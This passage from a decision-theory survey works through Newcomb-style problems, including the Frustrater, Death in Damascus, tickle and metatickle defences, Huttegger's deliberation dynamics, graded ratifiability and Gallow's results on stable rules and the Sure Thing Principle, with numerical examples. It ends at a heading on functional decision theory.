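The standard test is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In Solomon's version, each person gets a lottery ticket numbered from 1 to 100. In one choice, a safe lottery pays 1 unit of utility on every ticket, while a risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, 2 on tickets 2 to 11 and 1 on the rest. Many people prefer the safe lottery, although its expected utility is 1 and the risky lottery's is 1.09. The other choice is the same except that neither lottery pays anything on tickets 12 to 100.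 Now many people prefer the risky lottery, since they will probably get nothing either way. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences maximise expected utility.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits such preferences. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome, then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p). The probability of doing at least as well as that better outcome is p, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², chances of doing better than the worst outcome count for less, and the safe Allais lottery beats the risky one by 1 to 0.99.

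Solomon applies this to the Frustrater. Suppose the person's credence is 0.5 that he predicted the envelope and 0.25 that he predicted each box. Each box then gives her a probability of 0.75 of getting at least $50 and 0.25 of getting $100. With r(p) = p², a box is worth

0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25,

so she should take the envelope.

Risk aversion also changes where deliberation leads. If the person thinks the two boxes equally likely to have been predicted, and her credence that the Frustrater predicted the envelope is e, each box is worth 25(1 + e²). The envelope is better when e is below about 0.77, and the boxes are better when e is above that. Leaning towards the envelope raises e, so deliberation leads her to the point where the options tie. If the Frustrater is right nine times in ten, she is at that point about 85 per cent likely to take the envelope and 7 per cent likely to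 take each box.

Solomon doesn't say whether people should be averse to risk in this way. Causal decision theorists who think such aversion is permissible can adopt Buchak's theory, and those who disagree can dismiss the intuition about the envelope along with the preferences in Allais's choices. Either way, Solomon argues, the Frustrater raises no problem for them beyond the two they already had, instability and risk aversion.

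A variant by Borchert and Spencer counts against this explanation. They double the money in the boxes to $200 and leave $40 in the envelope, and think this does not weaken the intuition in favour of the envelope. But with r(p) = p², at least one box is now always worth 50 or more, so a person with that attitude to risk would never take the envelope. She would have to be considerably more cautious to prefer it. Solomon could reply that anyone who still insists on the envelope is relying on how badly people who take boxes usually do, a kind of reasoning that causal decision theorists already reject in Newcomb's problem.

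Risk aversion gives mixed results in Egan's cases. In Solomon's version of the Psychopath Button, Paul is 95 per cent sure that he is not a psychopath. He values dying at −1,000 and a world without psychopaths at 100. Pressing has an ordinary expected utility of 45, but its risk-weighted value is −7.25 with the risk function r(p) = p². He should therefore refrain, and deciding to refrain gives him no reason to change his mind.

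Mary's choice remains unstable. With the same r and Joyce's original figures, shooting is worth −4.4 to her at first, but 5.9 if she becomes certain that she will refrain. Her equilibrium probability of shooting falls from 0.32 to about 0.13, so risk aversion makes her less likely to shoot but doesn't make shooting wrong. Risk aversion makes no difference in the Damascus case, because the two cities carry the same risk.

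### Two Rooms

Spencer also argues against causal decision theory without relying on the intuition about the envelope. In his example Two Rooms, a person who enters Room 1 gets $35, and a person who enters Room 2 faces the Frustrater. Spencer holds that a rational person must prefer Room 2, because she would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a guaranteed $35, and having options besides the $40 should not make her worse off.

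Someone who knows that she always follows causal decision theory will choose Room 1, because she knows that in Room 2 she would take a box and the Frustrater would probably have predicted which one. If he is almost never wrong, entering Room 2 is worth almost nothing to her. Spencer also considers a less reliable Frustrater, who would make entering Room 2 worth $26.

Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is being someone who would take a box in Room 2, since a rational person doesn't need to protect herself from her own future choices. He doesn't think she is wrong to choose Room 1, given what she knows about herself. He also accepts that two rational choices in a row can lead to a certain loss of $15 when a different pair would have guaranteed a gain of $25.

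She would enter Room 2 if she could choose a whole plan at the start, such as "enter Room 2 and take box A". Spencer replies that she can't, because she can choose only a room now. Solomon mentions a possible solution, a plan-based version of causal decision theory that Gerard Rothfus proposed in 2022.

Solomon's main reply is that a risk-averse person would take the envelope in Room 2, and so would expect $40 there. But she can expect $40 only if she is confident that she will take the envelope. At the equilibrium he describes, she has a 15 per cent chance of taking a box, and so about a 13 per cent chance of getting nothing. If she evaluates Room 2 with r(p) = p², it is worth only about 30 to her, and she will choose the $35. She can't simply become certain that she would take the envelope, because each box would then be worth 45.25 to her, more than the envelope's $40. The reply works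 for someone much more averse to risk. With r(p) = p⁵, for example, a person who is certain of taking the envelope still prefers it to the boxes.

In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed describes a related case with two boxes, one containing $1 million and the other nothing. A person can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already determined which box she will ultimately take. Ahmed argues that causal decision theory tells her to decline the $1,000, even though she can foresee that declining will leave her $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way. She has to choose a risky box either way, so a dislike of risk does not obviously explain why declining the money seems wrong.

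## Does knowing your own inclinations make evidential and causal reasoning agree?

The man in Damascus would have a quieter night if he reasoned evidentially. V is 0.1 for both cities, so he may choose either and has no reason to reconsider. If the journey lowers his utility by 0.1, the tie breaks:

V(go to Aleppo) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0,

V(stay in Damascus) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

so he should stay. A much smaller cost would have the same effect, whereas in the causal calculation a small cost only shifts the point at which the cities tie.

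V does not depend on p, so there is no loop. V uses the probability of each entry given each act, and under Jeffrey conditionalization those probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever he is inclined to do. If he keeps raising the probability of the act with the higher V, p falls to 0 and stays there.

Although the man's decision is stable, the act he settles on is not ratifiable. Once he is certain that he will stay, going to Aleppo has a U of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for staying. He stays anyway, because he would take his going as a sign that the entry was Aleppo. Causal decision theorists complain that he is managing the news, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

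In the early 1980s, Richard Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory does not lead to such choices, at least in Newcomb's problem, if people know their own minds well enough. Their argument relies on P(K | A) changing as people learn about themselves.

### The tickle defence

Suppose people feel a tickle in the left little finger when, and only when, the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Anyone who has checked for the tickle knows what is in the box, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it.

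Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the idea to a smoker like Susan, whose habit and risk of cancer have a common cause, here a gene. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers. V is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. But if the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, a person who feels the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene. If her probability of cancer is now 0.8 whether or not she smokes, V is −7 for smoking and −8 for abstaining, so she should smoke, as causal decision theory recommends.

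Predictors don't usually cause tickles. Eells argued that a rational person nevertheless has something that works like one, which he called a metatickle: knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause produces both the prediction and the choice. A rational person chooses on the basis of beliefs and desires, so the common cause can influence the choice only by influencing them. If the person already knows what they are, the choice reveals nothing further about the common cause, and so nothing further about the prediction. If T describes the person's beliefs and desires, then

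P(K | A and T) = P(K | T).

Statisticians say that T screens off the state from the act. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. As Huttegger explains, Jeffrey thought people act on the credences they have at the end of deliberation, which already take account of any evidence the choice could have given them.

Imagine 200 people facing Newcomb's problem. Half have beliefs and desires that favour taking one box, and half have beliefs and desires that favour taking both. One person in ten does the opposite through a slip that the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor examines people's attitudes and reads nine out of ten correctly:

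| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes favour one box** | 90 people, 81 with the million | 10 people, 9 with the million |
| **Attitudes favour both boxes** | 10 people, 1 with the million | 90 people, 9 with the million |
| **Everyone** | 100 people, 82 with the million | 100 people, 18 with the million |

For a person who doesn't know their attitudes, the bottom row gives a V of $820,000 for one box and $181,000 for both. But within each of the other rows, the proportion of people with the million is the same whichever choice they make. Someone who knows that their attitudes favour one box has a 0.9 chance of the million either way, so V is $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both. For someone who knows they are in the other group, V is $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Everyone who knows which group they are in should therefore take both boxes.

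However, the screening has to be almost complete for V to favour taking both boxes. Taking both gains only $1,000, so V still favours one box if taking one raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Suppose that only 8 of the 10 people in the top row who took both boxes had found the million. V would then be $900,000 for one box and $801,000 for both, so a person who knew that their attitudes favoured one box should take only one.

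### What people may not know about themselves

David Lewis accepted that a fully rational person never faces a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act.

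Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice idealises. Causal decision theory, for instance, requires people to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be beyond them. He asks which theory better guides people who can follow it. This is a fair way to compare the theories, but it doesn't help a smoker who cannot tell how strong her craving is until she reaches for a cigarette. Evidential decision theory may still advise her to abstain because abstaining would be good news.

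Paul Horwich's objection applies even to people who know exactly what they believe and want. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a person may not know how their beliefs and desires produce their choice, and may doubt that they maximise expected utility. Their choice would then be evidence about how they decide, which the predictor may also have studied. Horwich himself rejects causal decision theory in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (Horwich, 1985), partly because it allows situations in which every possible act is irrational.

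### Deliberating towards a metatickle

Eells developed a dynamic version of the defence in 1984 to answer Horwich. In this version, a person calculates V, begins to lean towards an act, recalculates in light of that leaning, and continues until nothing changes. Eells claimed that this process would make the states independent of the acts.

Huttegger reconstructs a difficulty that Skyrms had already found for this approach in 1982. Suppose a person raises the probability of whichever act has the higher V, and the correlation between act and state disappears as they become certain what they will do. Let x be the probability of taking both boxes. For illustration, let the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both be 3.2x(1 − x). This difference is 0.8 when x is one half, and zero when x is 0 or 1.

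The two acts tie in V when the difference is 0.001, which happens at x = 0.0003 and x = 0.9997. Between these points taking one box has the higher V, so x falls. Below 0.0003 the correlation is so weak that taking both boxes has the higher V, so x rises. Anyone who starts undecided with x below 0.9997 therefore ends up 99.97 per cent sure of taking one box, but in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The acts tie there, so evidential decision theory permits taking one box, which causal decision theory forbids.

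Eells replied that people also feel an urgency to act, which makes them avoid indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not among the preferences that evidential decision theory takes into account, so Eells has proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why someone who is in a hurry and nearly sure of taking one box would end up taking both.

Even if deliberation makes the states independent of the acts, it may do so by giving a person the wrong beliefs. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines that he is in a cinema and wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice consciously. He is so suggestible that his going to the lobby would be a near-certain sign that there was popcorn.

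Staying in his seat has the higher U, because there is probably no popcorn, but going has the higher V. As he leans towards going, he becomes surer that he has seen the signal, and so that there is popcorn. If the correlation then disappears, he will be nearly certain that there is popcorn whether he goes or not, and going will have both the higher U and the higher V. The theories will then agree, but Sobel thinks they agree on the wrong act.

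He could have avoided the mistake at the start by recognising that his leaning came from calculating V, not from the signal, and so was not evidence of popcorn. But a subliminal influence makes it hard for him to know why he is leaning. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because once the correlation is gone, taking both boxes is better whatever the person believes about the million. In the popcorn case, as in Damascus, neither act is better in every state, so the choice depends on the beliefs the person ends up with.

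### Skyrms's theorem

In 1990, Skyrms considered models in which deliberation runs from time 0 to time 1. The person gives every act a probability strictly between 0 and 1 until the end, when one act gets probability 1. He proved that if the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, no coherent model of this kind makes U and V coincide in the limit from every coherent starting point.

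The phrase "in the limit" is necessary because the rejected act has probability zero at time 1, so V is undefined for it then. Skyrms therefore compares U at time 1 with the values V approaches as time 1 nears. "Coherent" means that nobody could make the person lose money for certain by offering a set of bets that each looked fair when offered.

The proof needs only one counterexample, and Skyrms uses the Nice Demon, with his rewards of 1 for a correctly predicted Act 1 and 2 for a correctly predicted Act 2. The person begins with these probabilities:

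| | The demon predicted Act 1 | The demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Act 2** | 0 | 0.1 |

The two zeros must stay at zero, because otherwise a bettor could make the person lose money whatever the demon does. At the start, she thinks the demon cannot be wrong, so she would think it fair to give away a bet that pays the bettor $1 if the demon is wrong. If she later gave the demon some chance of being wrong, the bettor could sell the bet back to her for a positive price.

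So at every time before 1, she is certain, conditional on doing either act, that the demon predicted that act. V therefore stays at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, and these are also its limits.

At time 1 she is certain of one act. If it is Act 1, continuity makes her certain that the demon predicted Act 1, so U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. If it is Act 2, U is 0 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. Neither pair matches the limits of V, which completes the proof.

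The theorem concerns the values of the acts, not how often the theories recommend different acts. A person who follows V in this example ends up certain of Act 2, and U then favours Act 2 as well. The recommendations differ only if she ends up certain of Act 1, as a causal deliberator who starts at 0.9 would. Skyrms also allows that the result may not be decisive, because a defender of Eells could argue that a suitably rational person would never start with such probabilities. The proof depends on the person being completely certain that the demon cannot err. If she had any doubt, there would be no zero probabilities to preserve, and the conditional probabilities could change without exposing her to that bet.

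### Huttegger's repair

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that people move towards the act with the higher V, but changes the assumption about when the correlation disappears. In Skyrms's 1982 model, it disappears only as people become certain what they will do, so deliberation can stop at a tie while some correlation remains. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational person to stop there, because if the act still seems to be evidence about the state, thinking further about one's own attitudes may reveal something relevant.

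He therefore adds a separate process, the independence dynamics. Whenever the million is more probable given one act than given the other, the higher probability falls and the lower one rises. Once equal, the two probabilities stay equal. This process continues even while the acts are tied in V.

Suppose that the probability of the million starts at 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both, and that the difference of 0.8 halves in each round. At first V is higher for taking one box, so the person leans that way. The difference is about 0.0016 after nine rounds and about 0.0008 after ten, which is below the critical value of 0.001. From then on, V is higher for taking both boxes. Huttegger shows that under these two processes, anyone who starts undecided and deliberates smoothly becomes certain of taking both boxes, whatever their initial inclination.

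In the simplest version of the model, where the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, the person ends up thinking there is an even chance that the million is there. Huttegger regards this as a side effect of that restriction. Without the restriction, the person can end up certain that they will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty.

The repair's predictable outcome is harder to reconcile with learning from evidence. In the table of 200 people, someone who doesn't know their own attitudes gives the million a probability of 0.5. Learning about themselves changes this to 0.9 or 0.1, but they cannot foresee which. In Huttegger's model, however, everyone who starts undecided ends up certain of taking both boxes. Someone who knew this at the start should already have been certain of taking both, for the same reason that a man in Damascus who foresees ending at p = 0.5 should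 already be at p = 0.5.

Huttegger allows that the correlation may persist, since deliberation can repeat itself without producing information, and a predictor may know more about how people decide than they do themselves. His result applies to people who act with what he calls integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. People who think that hidden factors also influence them are partly observers of their own behaviour, and for them the correlation may persist however long they deliberate.

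He adds that such people are in an uncomfortable position whichever theory they follow. A causal decision theorist who suspects hidden influences will still take both boxes, but she won't believe that her reasons fully explain her choice. But this is a problem about her agency rather than about what she should do. Causal decision theory can recommend both boxes whether or not the correlation disappears, whereas evidential decision theory can recommend them only if it does.

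### The repair in Damascus

Khan applied Huttegger's model to a traveller who values survival at 10 and pays 1 to flee. This is the man's problem with a travel cost of 0.1, multiplied by ten. Let g be the probability that the entry is Aleppo given that he goes, and let s be its probability given that he stays. In the man's units,

V(go to Aleppo) = 0.9 − g,

V(stay in Damascus) = s,

so the cities tie whenever g + s = 0.9. Khan calls the set of all such points the plane of indifference.

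The independence dynamics brings g and s together but does not determine where they meet. Khan thinks it most plausible that they meet halfway, because the man has no reason to trust one more than the other. Each then changes by the same amount in opposite directions, so their sum stays constant and his starting point determines the outcome. He ends up certain of staying if the sum is above 0.9 and certain of going if it is below 0.9. If it is exactly 0.9, his inclination never changes.

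With the usual figures, g is 0.9 and s is 0.1. They add up to 1 and meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 0.5 and going 0.4, so the man stays. Now suppose he thinks that Death is right about 80 per cent of people who go and 95 per cent of people who stay. Then g is 0.8 and s is 0.05, they meet at 0.425, and going is worth 0.475 compared with 0.425 for staying. He goes. In neither case does he end up divided between the cities, as Joyce's causal deliberator does. (Khan gives the causal equilibrium as a 0.474 probability of fleeing when Death is right 99 per cent of the time. The payoffs in fact put it at about 0.449, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

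Newcomb's problem is different because whether the acts tie depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, not their sum. The acts tie when the difference is 0.001. Any process that reduces the difference from 0.8 to zero has to pass through 0.001, whatever value the probabilities converge to, and once the difference is smaller than that, taking both boxes is better.

Khan considers whether g and s could change in some other way that would lead the man to the causal equilibrium. They would have to meet at exactly 0.45, just as his inclination reached the right value. If they met anywhere else, he would become certain of one city. If they met at 0.45 too early or too late, he would stop at the wrong inclination. Khan concludes that such agreement would be forced.

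This comparison holds the causal deliberator's conditional probabilities fixed but lets the evidential deliberator's change. Huttegger points out that causal decision theorists can have metatickles too. If the causal deliberator's g and s also start at 0.9 and 0.1 and converge to 0.5, the correlation that drives his loop weakens as he thinks. The value of p at which the cities have equal U falls from 0.4375 to 0.25 when g and s reach 0.6 and 0.4, and to 0 when they reach 0.55 and 0.45. After that, staying is better whatever he is inclined to do, and he too ends up certain of staying. Once g and s are equal, U and V are the same for each city, so the two theories cannot disagree.

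They agree, however, only because the man has stopped believing that Death can predict him. When g and s are equal, staying is at least as good as going only if his credence that the entry is Damascus is 0.55 or less. If he still had a credence of 0.9 that Death had foreseen his decision to stay, he would prefer Aleppo. A person in Newcomb's problem doesn't face this conflict, because taking both boxes is better even if the predictor foresaw it. The man in Damascus can be content with his decision only if he thinks he is an exception to Death's usual accuracy, and the original story gives him no reason to think so.

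## Can a decision rule avoid the instability, and what does it give up?

Under evidential decision theory, the best option for the man in Damascus does not depend on what he is inclined to do, but the theory also implies that people should take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Some philosophers who would take both boxes have devised new rules designed to be just as stable.

### What makes a rule stable

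Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can give a complete ranking of a person's acts, without cycles, using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, these values and probabilities don't change as the person's inclination changes, so the ranking cannot change either.

Gallow thinks that a theory doesn't genuinely permit an option if the option stops being permitted as soon as someone chooses it. In one example, a woman thinks she will very probably open door X. Door X is sure to lose her $100, and door P is sure to pay her $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw that she would open X, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, she should open Q, because she is nearly sure that it holds $101. But X is the worst door whatever the predictor foresaw, and if she doesn't open X,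 Q is empty. A stable theory can recommend P from the start.

Theories based on equilibrium can be stable too. Such a theory could count an act as rational if at least one deliberational equilibrium gives it a positive probability. The two tables determine the equilibria, so both cities would be permissible for the man at every value of p. Arntzenius's theory is stable in this sense. Joyce's is not, because a person's starting probabilities can affect which equilibrium they reach, as they do with the Nice Demon. But a stable theory of this kind still permits Mary, who may have a lesion that would spoil her aim, to shoot Alfred, since her equilibrium gives shooting a probability of 0.32.

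### Graded ratifiability

An act either is or isn't ratifiable, so the test is no help to the man when neither city passes. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020), and David James Barnett, in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), make it a matter of degree. If there are two acts, A's score is

U(A | A) − U(B | A),

and B's score is U(B | B) − U(A | B). The person should choose the act with the higher score.

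Gallow argues that an act can bring two kinds of news: how much good the world already contains, and how much good the act will add. On this view, evidential decision theory is wrong to count the first kind in an act's favor, and causal decision theory is wrong to ignore the second. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 1,000 and taking one scores −1,000, however likely the million is, so Gallow's rule recommends taking both.

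For Mary, the scores are the shortfalls she can expect after each decision, −16.7 for shooting and −7.9 for refraining, so the rule tells her to refrain. In the original Damascus problem, both cities score −0.8, so the man may choose either one, and he doesn't lose that permission by using it. If the journey costs 0.1, the scores are

go to Aleppo: 0 − 0.9 = −0.9,

stay in Damascus: 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7,

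so he should stay, as evidential decision theory also recommends.

The rule is closer to causal decision theory than it looks. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

[U(A | A) + U(A | B)] − [U(B | A) + U(B | B)],

which is twice the difference between U(A) and U(B) for someone who gives each act a probability of one half. So with two acts, graded ratifiability always agrees with the advice that causal decision theory gives to someone evenly divided between them. With the travel cost, for example, a man at p = 0.5 finds staying better by 0.1. With the Nice Demon, the rule recommends Act 2 to everyone, including a person who starts out 90 per cent sure of choosing Act 1.

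Pruss (2025), who arrived at the same rule independently, gives a simple case that supports using an even split. Box A contains $60 if a predictor foresaw that you would take B, and $10 otherwise. Box B contains $50 if the predictor foresaw that you would take A, and nothing otherwise. Neither choice is ratifiable. If A contained $50 or nothing, the boxes would be alike and you should be indifferent. Adding $10 to A in both cases should therefore make A the better choice. The rule also ranks A higher, scoring it at −40 and B at −60.

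However, the rule does not always match the intuition behind Egan's cases. In Joyce's version, where Mary loses only 10 if she misses, refraining has the larger shortfall, so under the rule she should shoot even though she will probably miss.

### Three or more acts

When there are more than two acts, scores that compare them in pairs can form a cycle. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R. If a predictor foresaw you choosing P, there is $50 in R. If it foresaw Q, there is $150 in P, and if it foresaw R, there is $100 in Q. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are spread evenly. P then beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15.

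According to Gallow, Barnett accepts such circular preferences. Gallow does not, and borrows a solution from a method of counting votes. The person lists the pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a circle with those above it. Here, this removes the weak preference for R over P, which leaves P as the best choice.

Gallow's rule has an advantage over starting from equal act probabilities. Suppose the man's fairy godmother has left cake in whichever city she predicted he would visit. She is right 90 per cent of the time if he goes to Damascus and 60 per cent if he goes to Aleppo. Causal decision theory favours Aleppo only if the probability that he goes there is above 0.8. If there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and he starts by giving each road the same probability, the probability of Aleppo starts at 0.83, so the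 theory favours going there. Gallow's rule recommends Damascus however many roads there are.

But the rule can also recommend an act that is worse than another in every state. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* uses such a case against the principle that forbids these choices. A person points at a black box or a white one and receives what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to point at. It is always right about people who point with their left hand, but does no better than chance with people who point with their right. Using the right hand costs $1.

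Pointing at black with the left hand pays $1 more than pointing at black with the right, whatever the boxes contain. Gallow's rule nevertheless recommends using the right hand. The preference for the left hand when pointing at the same box has a strength of only 2, while the preference for pointing at black with the right hand over white with the left has a strength of 98. The same holds with the colours exchanged. These four preferences form a cycle, which the rule resolves by keeping the stronger ones.

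Gallow accepts this result and points out that for every option here, there is another with more to be said for it. But the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that doing so pays more in every state. Anyone who denies that this settles the choice needs a different argument, and Spencer and Wells offer one based on the acts' actual value.

### Wedgwood's benchmark

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, takes his inspiration from Tolkien's wizard, who tells Frodo that all we have to decide is what to do with the time we are given. Wedgwood concludes that a person should compare options only within a state, since they cannot choose which state they are in. Each state therefore has a benchmark b(K), which can be the average value of the available options in that state. The score of an act is

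W(A) = Σ P(K | A) [u(A, K) − b(K)].

With two acts, this is exactly half the graded ratifiability score, so it ranks the acts the same way. Mary should refrain (−3.9) rather than shoot (−8.3), and people should take both boxes.

The average causes trouble when there are more than two options. In *Psychopath Button*, suppose that pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, that not pressing is worth 0, and that only psychopaths press. Wedgwood's rule recommends not pressing. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a blog post by Schwarz, adds a third option that nobody should take, worth −210 to a psychopath and −10 to anyone else. This lowers the benchmark for psychopaths to −100, so pressing now scores 10 and not pressing 0, and the rule recommends pressing instead.

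Wedgwood recognises the problem and suggests leaving "insane" options out of the average. Schwarz replies that one cannot simply remove every option that is worse than another in all states, because the rule itself sometimes ranks such an option first. In his example, a person can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that a twin will do the same:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
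|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| **Green** | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| **Neither** | $60 | $60 | $60 |

If both press neither, the benchmark is $100, because pressing red would have paid $200. Pressing neither therefore scores 60 − 100 = −40. Pressing green scores −30 and pressing red scores −35, so the rule recommends green. A person who follows it can expect to win nothing, although pressing neither guarantees $60.

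### The Sure Thing Principle

These failures might only show that nobody has found the right stable rule. Gallow's result from 2024 is more general: no plausible stable theory can keep a causal version of the Sure Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made central to decision theory. Suppose that the person's choice has no influence on whether E is true, and that acts A and B are equally rational if E is false. The principle then says that

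A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B supposing E.

For example, if someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, no money will change hands if it does. So you can decide by considering only what happens if it doesn't. Causal decision theory satisfies the principle.

Gallow's first proof makes two further assumptions. One is that an option is irrational if even its best outcome is worse than some fixed value that every other option is certain to exceed. Even evidential decision theorists accept this. The other is that when people are neutral about risk, so that a 50% chance of $100 is as good to them as a certain $50, a stable theory's verdict should depend only on how much each act is worth supposing they do that act, and how much it is worth supposing they do each of the others.

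The proof can be set in Damascus. Suppose Death never errs, but there is a 0.2 probability, whatever the man does, of a flood that will kill everyone in Damascus and keep Death away from Aleppo. The expected values are then:

| | Supposing he goes | Supposing he stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0.8 | 0 |

The argument has four steps:

1. If the flood comes, going is worth 1 and staying 0, so going is more rational.
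2. If it doesn't come, the cities are exactly alike. Each is worth 0 if he chooses it and 1 if he chooses the other, so a stable theory must rank them equally.
3. By the Sure Thing Principle, going is therefore more rational overall.
4. The principle also implies that multiplying a column by a positive number, or adding the same amount to both its entries, makes no difference. Subtracting 0.2 from the first column and dividing by 0.6 gives 0 and 1. The table is now the same as the one without a flood, so the cities must be equally rational, which contradicts step 3.

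The fourth step works because we can add a state where both acts have the same outcome but which is more likely given one act than the other. The principle requires the person to ignore that state, but including it shrinks and shifts one column of the table.

Graded ratifiability violates the Sure Thing Principle at this point. In a version of the case without the flood, four in ten of the people who go to Aleppo have already swallowed a slow poison that will kill them wherever they are, while nobody who stays has. If the man is poisoned, both cities are worth 0, and if he isn't, they are exactly alike, so the principle requires indifference. But going scores −0.6 and staying −1, so the rule recommends Aleppo. The scores differ because a man who goes there is less likely to have had any chance of saving himself by staying.

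That is a strange reason to travel. A defender of stability could reply that the principle is most plausible when the act provides no evidence about the state to be ignored, and that in this case it does provide such evidence. This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the principle as a general rule.

Gallow also shows that weakening the principle does not help. The weaker version applies only when A and B have exactly the same outcome if E is false. It still leads to a contradiction if one may always remove an option that is certain to do worse than every other. Suppose one of three boxes, A, B or C, contains a prize worth 1, with these probabilities:

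| | If the person takes A | If the person takes B | If the person takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize in A** | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| **Prize in B** | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| **Prize in C** | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The three boxes have the same role in this pattern, so a stable theory must rank them equally. If the prize is in C, both A and B are empty, so under the weaker principle the person can ignore that state when comparing them. A and B must still rank equally after she does. But C is now certain to be empty, and she can remove it from the options. If she takes A, A is worth 2/5 and B is worth 3/5. If she takes B, A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 2/3. Even B's lower value is greater than A's higher value, so the two cannot rank equally.

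Neither proof applies to causal decision theory, because the theory is unstable. It also violates the assumption about removing bad options, because in the three-door problem merely expecting to open X makes Q look better than P.

### Choosing what one knows to be best

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that a person may always choose an option they know to be their best. In the Nice Demon case, someone knows that they will choose Act 1 and that the demon has predicted it. Act 1 will pay them 1, and Act 2 would pay nothing. Yet Act 1 scores 1 and Act 2 scores 2, so graded ratifiability forbids the act they know to be better.

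In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow agrees that defenders of the rule must reject the platitude, but argues that causal decision theory and Spencer's own theory conflict with it too. This is easiest to see if knowledge doesn't require certainty. Someone may then know that they will choose an act and that it is best, but still give a small probability to another act being enormously better. Causal decision theory could recommend the other act. If so, the platitude doesn't favour causal decision theory over its stable rivals. But the Nice Demon case remains awkward for graded ratifiability, because the conflict there doesn't depend on doubt.

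### Both boxes and the envelope

Graded ratifiability is appealing partly because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the safe envelope in the original Frustrater problem. If the predictor in the Frustrater problem never errs, someone who takes a box gets $40 less than they would have got from the envelope, while someone who takes the envelope gets only $10 less than they would have got from either box.

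But the verdict depends on how much money is in the boxes. When Borchert and Spencer double the total to $200, taking the envelope means missing out on $60, which is more than the $40 you lose by taking a box. The rule then recommends taking a box, although an infallible Frustrater will have left it empty. Gallow's comparison of a box with the envelope leaves out the $200 in the other box.

Borchert and Spencer combine this version with Newcomb's problem. The person may also pay $20 for the envelope instead of simply taking it. A second predictor has rewarded anyone it expected to pay by adding $40 to the envelope and to each box. The payoffs in dollars are these:

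| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted taking the envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | 0 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| **Take B** | 200 | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| **Take the envelope** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Pay for the envelope** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should not pay, because taking the envelope without paying is $20 better in every state. Someone who prefers the envelope to a box when the boxes hold $200 should also prefer the envelope here. Borchert and Spencer conclude that a person with both intuitions should take the envelope without paying.

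Neither standard theory agrees. V is 60 for paying, 40 for taking the envelope and 0 for taking a box, while at least one box always has a U at least 60 higher than the envelope's. Averaging V and U does not help, because paying beats taking the envelope if V has more than half the weight, and one of the boxes beats it otherwise. Graded ratifiability recommends a box, as it did before the extra option was available.

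Spencer had devised another rule. It starts from the fullest description of everything the person cannot influence, and removes successive stretches of history from that description until some act is best both by the person's present credences and on the supposition that they do it. This rule recommends paying. But if the case is changed so that one prediction determines only what is in the envelope and the other only what is in the boxes, the rule recommends taking the envelope for free, even though every act has the same U and V as before. Borchert and Spencer count this against the rule.

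Their argument does not prove that no rule can satisfy both intuitions. It also gives people a reason to doubt one of the intuitions, as does Solomon, who attributes the preference for the envelope to risk aversion.

### Functional decision theory

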